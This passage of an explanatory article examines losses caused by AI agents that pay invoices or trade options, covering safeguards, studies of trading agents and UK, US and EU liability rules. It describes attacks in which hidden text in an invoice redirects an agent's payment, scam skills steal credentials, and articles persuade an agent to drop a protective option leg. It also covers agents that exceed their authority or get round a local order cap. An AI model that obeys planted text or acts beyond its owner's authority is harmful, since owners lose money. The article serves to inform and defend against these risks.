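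Technology groups want some of the same things as the banks. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he calls for open standards that let anyone verify a human's authorisation and the limits on it. His proposal would do more to enforce an owner's spending cap than the disclosure the banks call for, because a merchant could check the limit before accepting a payment.

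NatWest's *Agentic payments trust will define the future* reports that merchants fear losing direct contact with customers, competing on price alone and paying new intermediaries. The banks' paper also warned of a surge in payment disputes, which merchants would have to handle. A shared record might make those disputes easier to settle, but somebody would have to pay to maintain it.

### Insuring or bonding an agent's losses

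Spending limits reduce losses but don't reimburse them. In April 2026, Fortune reported on proposals to cover losses caused by agents with insurance or a bond. With insurance, the owner or the agent's operator pays a premium, and the insurer covers a loss. With a bond, the operator sets money aside in advance, and customers who lose money can claim from it.

A cap makes insurance much easier to price because it limits each claim. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 owners for up to $2,000 each and expects one in 1,000 to lose the full amount in a year. It would pay out $200,000, or $2 per owner before its own costs. These figures are invented, and a real insurer would struggle to estimate the loss rate because nobody seems to have measured how often agents lose money.

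The larger difficulty is that many losses may come at once. Thousands of agents may run on the same model and fall for the same planted text, whereas house fires in different cities are mostly unrelated. If one attack worked on a fifth of the insured agents, the insurer would owe $40 million. The insurer could reduce that risk by covering agents that run on different models. It could also limit its total payout, but that would leave some owners short when many of them needed the money.

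A bond has the same weakness. A $1 million bond could repay 500 owners who each lost $2,000, but if 5,000 owners lost that much, each would get back only $200. Before relying on a bond, an owner should find out how many customers share it and who decides whether a claim is valid. If the agent's operator decides, it is judging claims that it would have to pay.

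## Setting loss limits for agents that trade

A $50 payment can't cost more than $50, so a cap on payments also caps the loss. The same is true of some trades. If an agent buys $500 of shares with the owner's own money, the owner can lose at most $500. But other trades can lose far more than the amount of the order, and a few have no maximum loss, so an agent can empty the account even if it keeps every order within the cap.

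In a short sale, for example, the agent borrows a share, sells it for $100 and has to buy it back later. If the price has risen to $300 by then, the owner loses $200, and the possible loss is unlimited because there is no cap on the price. Options can be just as dangerous, and it is easier to miss the change that makes them dangerous.

### How a $400 risk becomes $9,900

An option is a contract to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, called the strike, by a set date. A put gives its holder the right to sell at the strike, and a call gives the right to buy. A standard US contract covers 100 shares. The buyer pays a fee, called the premium, and can't lose more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must go through with the deal if the holder wants it.

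Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give the example of a trader who expects a stock not to fall below $100. She sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys one with a strike of $95. The first brings in $1 a share more than the second costs, so she collects $100 per contract. If the stock falls to $80, she has to buy shares at $100, but the put she bought lets her sell them at $95. She loses $5 a share, minus the $1 she collected, or $400 per contract. Traders call this combination a spread and each option in it a leg.

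If she leaves out the second leg, nothing protects her below $95:

| Share price on the last day | Result with both legs | Result without the 95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The $9,900 is slightly too high because Wang and Saxena assume that she collects $1 a share with or without the 95 put. If that put cost $1.50 a share, leaving it out would raise her income to $2.50 a share and reduce her largest possible loss to $9,750. She would lose that much only if the stock became worthless. A fall to $80 is far more likely, and her loss would still be more than four times as large as it would be with the put.

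Selling a call without owning the shares is worse, because the potential loss is unlimited and the seller can end up owing the broker money. In 2018, a fund run by people had sold uncovered options on natural gas when the gas price jumped 18%. The fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more.

A cap on order size doesn't stop an agent from selling a put without buying the protective put that limits the loss. The trade involves one contract either way, and the dangerous version brings in more cash. An attacker could also persuade an agent to skip the protective put without lying to it. For example, an article might point out that protective puts expire worthless in most months and reduce returns. This is usually true, so a filter that looks for false claims or planted instructions wouldn't flag it.

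### How 26 options agents limit losses

Wang and Saxena searched GitHub and found 765 repositories, of which 215 contained a system that used a language model for options decisions. They then picked 26 systems, including some from outside that search, and checked each for 18 safeguards. They gave a safeguard full credit only if something other than the model enforced it.

| Type of system | Scored | Can place orders | Can trade without a compulsory human step | Can reach unlimited loss | Limit outside the model |
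|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' agent interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, fewer than 20 stars | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

None of the 26 systems verified where its news and other text came from, and none compared its market data with a second source. The interfaces of OKX, Public and Webull had the weakest protection. They let an agent sell uncovered options with no approval and no outside limit on the order. Webull's software included size limits, but the code that checks options orders never used them.

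Human approval doesn't necessarily limit losses. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation required customers to approve every order, but an approved order could expose them to unlimited loss. A customer who sees a routine trade that earns her $100 may not notice that a leg is missing.

Wang and Saxena count compulsory approval as a limit outside the model, which seems to be why they credited these two brokers with having one. Apart from those two, tastytrade is the only one of the eight broker interfaces credited with an automatic limit on every order. The score for Interactive Brokers appears out of date, since the broker announced in October that eligible clients could let an AI trade without approving each order.

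The study measures what documents and code allow, not what customers have lost. The researchers did not attack any running agent and found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent. They scored each system in its most permissive configuration, with the highest level of options approval a customer can get. Many customers don't have that approval, so their agents couldn't sell uncovered calls. One person scored the first systems, and language models helped score the 13 added later. Nobody independently repeated the scoring, so borderline scores could easily change.

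The 215 repositories are also a poor measure of how many people use such agents. About 60% of them appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest, and three-quarters had no stars. The two best-protected systems each had eight fully enforced safeguards, but one had no stars and the other had three. No broker interface had more than three such safeguards.

### What three brokers let an agent do

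Robinhood, tastytrade and Alpaca limit agents in quite different ways:

| Broker | Money the agent can trade | Options it can trade | Who confirms an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The balance of a separate agent account | Bought options and perhaps some sold ones, but no uncovered sales | The customer by default for built-in agents; optional for outside agents |
| tastytrade | Every account the credential reaches | Whatever the customer's approval allows, including uncovered sales | The agent itself, unless the customer's AI app also asks her |
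| Alpaca | The account that the API key belongs to | Bought options, spreads and covered sales, but no uncovered sales | Nobody, unless the customer's AI app asks her |

Robinhood's separate account is the clearest protection. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can see balances and transactions in all of the customer's accounts but can trade in only one. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says approvals are on by default for the agents built into its app. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents and that not every customer has them.

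Sources differ on which options trades a Robinhood agent can make. Finder, citing the broker's documentation, reports that agents can buy options but can't place orders with several legs. Wang and Saxena read the order tool's description, which also allowed spreads and some sales of options. The permissions have also changed quickly. An earlier version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* allowed agents only to buy and sell stocks, so a customer who connected an agent then should check what it can do now. If she doesn't want it to trade options, she can remove options trading from the account, as Robinhood's *Options investing* explains.

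In its announcement, tastytrade promises a separate confirmation before an agent places or changes an order, but the agent can give that confirmation itself. According to tastytrade's *MCP Server*, the agent first submits a trial order and receives a code, valid for 60 seconds, which it must include with the real order. The code works only for that exact order, so an agent can't use the code from a one-share trial to buy a thousand shares. This check doesn't stop an agent that has already decided to make a bad trade.

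The software also refuses orders that would use more than $50,000 of the customer's buying power, the money available for trades, unless she changes that limit. An uncovered put can lose much more than the buying power it uses. If the broker sets aside a typical $2,000 for each put in the earlier example, the cap allows 25 contracts, which together could lose $247,500.

This software runs on the customer's own computer, so an agent that can read its settings could bypass both the code and the cap by sending orders directly to tastytrade. The software connects to real accounts unless the user chooses the practice version. A read-only setting turns off all trading tools.

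Kraken, a crypto exchange, has a similar weakness. Its agent interface leaves live trading off by default. Once the customer turns it on, each dangerous action requires an acknowledgement, which the agent adds to its own request.

Alpaca's protection comes mainly from its rules as a broker. *Are there any level 3 options strategies that are not supported* confirms that Alpaca does not allow uncovered sales of options, even if an agent requests them. Alpaca (2025) advises customers to check orders on its dashboard "before or after submitting trades", though checking afterwards is often too late. The setup guide *Alpaca MCP Server* shows how a customer can restrict an agent to market data, but all tools are on by default.

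A ban on uncovered sales doesn't rule out large losses. Alpaca still lets an agent sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. With $10,000 in the account, the agent could leave out the 95 put and risk $9,900, though the customer couldn't end up owing the broker money. Wang and Saxena say that the ban prevents the missing-leg attack, but they acknowledge that these cash-backed puts can lose nearly the full strike price. An account with only $2,000 would be safer because it couldn't back the sale.

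### False news and false account data

An agent can also lose money by acting on a false report. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, which took over four minutes per decision in the most popular design. No design both tracked where its news came from and required a second source. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The designs are research prototypes that can't place real orders, so these gaps start to matter when somebody connects one to a broker.

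The researchers then gave three current models 300 shares and an unsourced headline claiming that US regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

The models also responded to hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 about the company Emulex. Gemini usually recognised a false 2013 report of explosions at the White House, and sold in only 28% of cases. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%. It had apparently relied on memory of the old hoax, which wouldn't help with a new one. Luna almost always held its shares in the White House test, usually because the report needed confirmation.

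The models had to answer from a single prompt, so they couldn't look for a second report. An agent with web search might do better, but a second source helps only if it is independent, and many websites copy each other's news within minutes.

False information about the account itself can be even more harmful. The researchers cite TradeTrap, an earlier test on historical prices. In that test, an agent given false information about its own holdings lost 61% instead of gaining 0.9%. It built up positions worth more than six times its money. An owner can reduce this risk by having the agent get balances directly from the broker rather than through a skill written by a stranger.

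### Losses without an attacker

There is little public evidence on whether trading agents make money. The Information wrote in summer 2026 that it was probably too early for the firms involved to judge. Robinhood has since reported about 200,000 agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, according to Finder, but those figures don't show how many customers made a profit.

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money for a public contest, which they combined with borrowed money to trade crypto. When the contest ended in early November, four had lost money. GPT-5 had lost more than 60%, while the winner, Qwen3 Max, had gained about 22%. Those models are now old, and a single run of under three weeks isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck.

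A technical fault can cause a trading error even when the model's judgment is sound. The *Agent Quickstart* from tastytrade warns that the broker does not recognise repeated orders as duplicates. If an agent orders $1,000 of shares, loses its connection before receiving a reply and sends the order again, the owner may end up with $2,000 of shares. Before resending, the agent should check its list of orders, which it can do reliably if it gives each order a unique label.

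A cap on the size of each order would have stopped the bot that, according to Finder, sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. It wouldn't stop a program that keeps sending orders of ordinary size. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. That software used no AI, but an agent stuck in a loop could lose the money in a small account the same way.

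Many agents can also lose money together. Wang and Saxena put copies of the three models' trading decisions into a simulated market and triggered a crash that would have lowered the price by 9.2%. With 400 agents that traded like DeepSeek, the price fell 17.3% because they sold as it dropped. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions didn't deepen the crash because that model didn't react to price changes alone. The simulation had one thinly traded stock, and all the agents owned it. The same number of agents would hardly affect the price of a large company's shares.

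### What regulators have said

US rules for brokers already cover part of the problem. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to markets to check orders for errors and for excessive size or credit before sending them. Wang and Saxena point out that limits on order size and credit don't necessarily cap the loss on an option.

FINRA's Rule 2360 also requires brokers to approve each customer for options trading. The broker considers the customer's experience and finances, but not the software that will place the orders. An experienced trader with permission to sell uncovered options may therefore let a newly installed agent sell them for her.

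FINRA's 2026 oversight report named agents that act without human validation as an emerging risk for brokers to manage, according to Finder. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about trading agents, including whether the agents might all make the same trades at once, and asked for answers by 31 July. The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. These warnings mostly concern firms and markets, and none sets a maximum loss for a retail customer's agent.

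### Limits that the agent can't change

Wang and Saxena argue that brokers should limit agents to positions with a fixed maximum loss. Selling uncovered options would need a separate approval that the agent can't give itself. By their count, this would remove the risk of unlimited loss from six of the eight broker interfaces without any change to the agents. Some experienced traders sell uncovered options deliberately and would have to place those orders themselves. The rule wouldn't cover an agent that logs in with the customer's password, unless the broker can distinguish the agent from the customer.

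The broker can calculate the largest possible loss before it accepts an order. For the spread in the example, the result in dollars when the share price ends at *S* is:

100 × [1 − max(100 − *S*, 0) + max(95 − *S*, 0)]

Each "max" term equals the difference in brackets if positive, and zero otherwise. When all the options expire on the same day, the largest loss from a fall in the price occurs at a price of zero or at one of the strikes, so software needs to check only those prices. It must also check whether the account has sold more calls than its shares and bought calls can cover, because then the loss has no limit. Here the worst result is −$400. Without the last term, the 95 put, it would be −$9,900.

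Only 4 of the 22 systems that could place orders calculated and enforced a maximum loss in this way. The calculation has to include what the account already holds, because an agent could open the spread today and sell the protective put tomorrow, and the second order would seem harmless by itself. The broker should also carry out both legs together, since the customer is exposed if only the sale goes through.

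If the broker asks the customer to approve a trade, it should show her this figure on a device the agent doesn't control. "Maximum loss: $9,900" is a much better warning than a list of strike prices.

As with payments, the owner needs a daily limit as well as a limit on each trade. But a daily limit can miss slow losses. An agent that loses 1% every trading day would never reach a 2% daily limit, but after 60 trading days it would have lost about 45% of the money. So the owner also needs a limit on the total loss since she funded the account. If the agent reaches that limit, it can't trade until she allows it again.

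Stopping the agent doesn't sell what it has already bought, so the loss can keep growing. A stop-loss order can limit the loss by selling when the price falls to a chosen level, but the price may drop past that level before the sale goes through. Wang and Saxena recommend halting agents without selling, because stop-losses in their simulation triggered each other and caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. That makes sense for a market full of identical agents, but one person selling $2,000 of bitcoin won't cause a crash.

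The freelancer wanted an agent to sell if a coin fell too far. Many exchanges let her place a stop-loss order herself, which works without a language model. If she still wants an agent to choose trades, she can give it a separate account with money she can afford to lose, and turn off borrowing, short selling and options. The agent could still lose everything in that account, but she wouldn't owe the broker anything.

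## Responding to a loss and working out who bears it

Suppose the freelancer finds a payment she doesn't recognise. Until she knows the cause, she should assume a thief has her credentials, because that is the case where delay would do the most harm.

1. **Stop the agent.** She should close the program and disconnect its computer from the internet. A deceived agent may still be making payments, and malware may still be uploading files. She shouldn't wipe the computer yet, because that would destroy evidence.
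2. **Revoke keys and sessions from a clean device.** Malware on the old computer could copy each new password as she types it, so she needs a phone or computer that has never run the agent or the skill. She should start with her email, since anyone who can read it can reset her other passwords. Then she should delete the API keys, disconnect the agent at the bank or broker, and sign out every device.
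3. **Move what remains.** Nobody can cancel a private key, so she needs a new wallet with a new seed phrase. At the bank, she should ask for a freeze. Anyone who phones and tells her to move her balance to a "safe account" is a thief.
4. **Keep the logs.** She should save the agent's conversations and payment requests, its settings, the skill's folder and the transaction numbers. She also needs the original invoice or email, because a screenshot won't show hidden text.
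5. **Notify the bank or exchange.** It may be able to stop a payment or freeze the money at the receiving end, and her right to a refund may depend on how quickly she reports the loss. She should also tell the police and, if a skill was involved, the repository.

Sometimes the order of steps should change. If a thief may have a wallet's private key, the user should move the crypto first, because the thief can empty the wallet in seconds. If money is leaving a bank account, the user should stop the agent and then phone the bank immediately.

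The logs matter because the bank's records may show only that the right software used the right credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a payment between two companies' agents where neither company recorded which agent did what, or on whose authority, so neither would have a clear chain of evidence in a dispute. *Acting with AI* (2026) predicts that a court would examine the user's instruction, the agent's messages, the payment terms, any approvals and the warnings the user saw.

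### Why removing the skill is not enough

After the owner uninstalls a scam skill, the thief still has the keys and passwords already copied from her computer, and an infostealer that the skill installed as a separate program may still be there. She has to replace every secret stored on that computer, including passwords for accounts the agent never used. Once she has saved the logs, she should erase the computer and reinstall its operating system. Restoring the agent's old folder from a backup could bring back the skill, or a false memory containing instructions to pay the thief.

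### A hidden instruction in an invoice, under UK law

In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026), Arzu Abbasova of RUSI, a British security think tank, imagines a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner never clicks a malicious link or approves the payment. Suppose the invoice is for £900.

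UK rules offer two routes to a refund. The first covers payments the customer didn't authorise. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it, and she can consent in advance. The bank can therefore argue that she consented to this payment when she set the agent up to pay invoices.

She can reply that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not a recipient named in a hidden sentence. Abbasova distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from broader permission to choose recipients, and finds that the rules don't make clear which one an owner grants. A list of approved accounts would therefore help the owner legally as well as technically, because it shows what she agreed to. A signed mandate could also show this.

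How the agent got access can also affect who bears the loss. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), customers in Britain usually give consent when they authenticate a payment, for example with a PIN or fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods. If the agent used the owner's password, the bank may say that the payment passed its checks and was authorised. It may also argue that, even if the payment was unauthorised, the owner is liable for the whole loss because sharing the password was grossly negligent.

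The bank would have to support such a claim with evidence, and its record that somebody used her credentials isn't necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorised and she wasn't grossly negligent, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. It can make her bear at most £35 of the loss. She must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after it left her account.

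A payer can't rely on the fact that the invoice had the supplier's correct name, because a bank that pays the account number it received has carried out the payment correctly under the regulations. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover money sent to a wrong number.

The second route covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses. *Mitigating APP fraud through behavioural economics*, by Middleton, Kopra and French, reports that the sending and receiving firms share the cost, up to £85,000 per claim, and repaid £112 million in the first nine months. Sakharova's *The PSR's new fraud refund rules* adds that victims should get their money within five days, and that the rules cover firms using Faster Payments, Britain's main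 system for instant bank transfers.

The business in the example is small enough to qualify, but the fraudster deceived its software. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) defines an APP scam as one where a consumer "is manipulated, deceived or persuaded into authorising a payment". The owner never saw the hidden text, so it did not deceive or persuade her. Abbasova points out that the rules don't cover what happens when the target is software.

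A bank could try to reject both claims by arguing that the agent's payment counts as the owner's but the agent's deception doesn't. This looks unfair, but it isn't quite a contradiction, because the owner personally consented months earlier and the fraudster later deceived only the software. Still, the reimbursement rules are meant to protect people from fraudsters who get them to send money, as this one did. If the bank refuses, the owner can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances.

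UK authorities have acknowledged the problem but have not settled it. In July 2026, HM Treasury wrote that the payment regulations predate the development of AI, and asked whether the rules on consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. Its consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). In its AI plan for financial services, the government also calls uncertainty over liability a material barrier, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*.

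In March, Britain's competition regulator confirmed that existing consumer law applies to transactions by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Those protections help a customer in a dispute with a real shop but are of little use against a thief with a false invoice. No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on who bears the loss when planted text makes an agent pay.

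### The same invoice in the United States

Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers, would probably not help this business. It covers accounts that a person opened "primarily for personal, family, or household purposes", according to *§ 1005.2 Definitions* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. A freelancer who pays a business invoice from her household account might still qualify, because coverage depends on the account's main purpose, not the purpose of each payment.

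Business transfers mostly fall under state commercial law and the customer's contract with the bank. Liability depends mainly on whether the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. If the agent used valid credentials and passed that procedure, the business will usually bear the loss.

The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled whether the user or the bank bears a loss. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), it explains that users who give their credentials to a person or an AI are responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank that access was revoked or the bank breached its own security procedures. Goodwin sees more legal risk in disputes between users and the companies that run agents.

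### A consumer's agent under Regulation E

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer made it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. This excludes transfers made by someone to whom she gave an access device, meaning a card, code or other way into the account. She is fully liable for those transfers, even if the person exceeded the authority she gave, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker.

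Goodwin applies this exception to AI agents, even when they go beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), even though it lobbies for banks, which would benefit from Goodwin's reading. It asks whether connecting an agent counts as providing an access device, and what happens if somebody compromises the agent.

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which includes a company that runs an agent for customers but not a program on the consumer's own laptop. Treating the program as the consumer's own tool might not help her either, because the bank could then say she made the transfer herself.

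| What happened | Probable result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A scam skill copies the bank password and a thief makes the transfer | Unauthorised, because the thief obtained the access device by fraud |
| The agent misunderstands her and pays the wrong person | The consumer bears the loss |
| Planted text makes the agent pay a thief | Unclear: she gave access to the agent, but never to the thief |
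| The agent pays after she has told the bank it no longer has permission | Unauthorised |

The last row is a good reason to tell the bank explicitly that the agent may no longer make transfers, even after disconnecting it.

If the transfer was unauthorised, the consumer's loss depends on how quickly she reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen access device:

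| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for transfers within the 60 days, plus all later ones that an earlier report would have prevented |

In one of Benton's examples, a consumer learns on Monday that a thief has her debit card. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. She can lose $500 of the $700. If she had called on Wednesday, the bank would have frozen the account and she would have lost at most $50. To keep that $50 limit, she has to report the theft within two business days, not counting the day she learns of it.

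The bank can't raise these limits even if the consumer was careless, for example by writing her PIN on the card. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't lose the protection for installing an unvetted skill. This is more generous than the British rule, under which gross negligence can make her liable for the whole loss.

The limits don't cover bad trades. When an agent buys shares through a regulated broker, the money has gone into an investment. If the price falls, the consumer has to rely on the broker's rules or a claim against whoever caused the error.

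### The European position

The invoice example raises the same question about consent in the EU, because the British regulations put the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, into national law. According to the law firm Ashurst, PSD2 also treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented. But the directive has no general equivalent of Britain's APP reimbursement, so a business found to have consented has fewer ways to recover its money than it would in Britain.

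Prevention may work better. EU payment firms must offer to check whether the payee's name matches the account, according to The Payments Association, a British industry group. In the invoice example, the supplier's name probably wouldn't match the thief's account. The check helps only if the mismatch stops the payment or the owner sees the warning, because an agent following planted instructions might continue anyway.

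The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, probably wouldn't make an agent's maker repay the £900. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the directive treats software and AI as products and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. But it mainly compensates people for injury and damage to property or data, and purely financial losses don't qualify by themselves. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability.

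Chargeflow, which sells software for handling card disputes, reports that the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The act, which isn't yet law, would cover consumer contracts that AI agents make, and would require control settings and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### Card disputes and crypto transfers

US law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the card networks generally reduce that to zero. But a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether an agent that exceeds its instructions has such authority.

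Cards also allow chargebacks, in which the bank takes the money back from the seller. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests that banks can often undo a purchase if the customer believes the agent exceeded its authority. That sounds optimistic, since the seller can answer that the customer gave the agent the card. The customer has a much stronger claim if a monitor the agent bought never arrived, because it doesn't matter who chose the shop. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October rules added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents.

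Confirmed crypto transfers are usually irreversible. The bankers' association says it is unclear how Regulation E applies to crypto payments. HM Treasury plans to bring some stablecoins, which track the value of ordinary money, under UK payment rules, but many stablecoins issued overseas would remain outside them. A legal right to a refund only helps if a company owes the refund, and no company does if the owner alone controls the wallet.

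A victim of cryptocurrency theft has the best chance of recovering her money if the thief sends the coins through an exchange or holds a stablecoin whose issuer can freeze it. She should send the transaction number to both the exchange and the issuer immediately. She should ignore strangers who offer to recover the money for an upfront fee, which is a common second scam.

### Who should pay

The simplest answer is that the user bears the loss, because she chose the agent and decided what it could do. Banks often can't check her instructions. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A dishonest customer could tell her agent to buy something and then deny having done so.

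Users can't inspect a model for weaknesses, and even careful account holders may lose money. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. It would make account holders responsible mainly for deliberate acts, such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding required warnings. That seems too lenient towards someone who gives an agent their full login when a credential with a $100 limit would do.

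The best evidence for making banks reimburse victims comes from Britain's rules on authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Frontier Economics (2026) found that the value of this fraud had fallen since the rules began, and that the duty to reimburse appeared to be a key reason. It found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour had affected reported fraud, which weakens the objection that refunds make people careless. Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere.

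Banks reply that they didn't choose the agent and can't control it. The lawyer John Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". Several banks already block agents, and banks facing those costs might block more. But British banks may not be free to block every agent. The law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether their duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers requires them to accommodate people who want autonomous payments.

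The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind banks, merchants and agent developers. Such rules could spread the cost, but they would bind only those who join, and a free program on someone's laptop may have no company behind it that could join.

The agent's maker can often prevent the loss more easily than the bank can. *Acting with AI* discusses an agent that was asked to arrange networking at Davos and agreed to a five-figure sponsorship. It argues that the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such commitments without spending caps, limited authority or suitable confirmation. The same argument applies to the invoice example, because a well-designed payment agent shouldn't let an email replace a supplier's verified account number.

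Legal scholars cited in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) propose defective design and unjust enrichment as grounds for suing developers. An unjust enrichment claim would make developers give up profits earned unfairly at others' expense. Either kind of claim might encourage safer products, but neither is much use to someone who has lost £900. Participants at the bankers' association's symposium doubted that many consumers could pursue small claims, given legal costs and contracts that require private arbitration. With OpenClaw, it is also hard to identify the developer, because volunteers may have written the software, another company supplies the model, and the owner chose the settings.

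The legal position is clearer when a company offers payments as a service. In Britain, licensed firms that start payments for customers remain responsible for their systems, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In the United States, the CFPB explains that Regulation E's definition of a financial institution includes companies that issue an access device and agree to provide transfers. A company that gives customers an agent with its own payment credential might therefore owe them the same protections that a bank does.

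In the invoice example, the hidden text arrived by email, so the skill repository played no part. With a scam skill, only the repository can remove the skill for everyone. The Payments Association (2026) makes a similar argument about social media, where many scams begin before a bank is involved. Its members are payment firms that would like others to share the cost, but its argument also applies to repositories.

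If a free repository had to pay for every theft, it might shut down or exclude unknown authors, and people might then get skills from sites with no screening. A narrower rule would make the repository pay only if it left a skill up after a credible warning. That rule could have covered OmniCog, which was still on ClawHub about two months after researchers exposed it.

British law already has a workable model for payments started by licensed firms. The bank refunds an unauthorised payment first, and the firm that started it compensates the bank if it was at fault. Extending this model to deceived agents, with a cap, would get the small business its £900 back quickly, and the companies could then use the logs to dispute who was at fault. The agent provider must be able to pay, which is one reason to consider the insurance or bond that *Delegation Rights* suggests for high-risk providers. An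 owner who gave a free program her bank password might still bear her own loss, but she would have had a clear reason to choose a safer connection.
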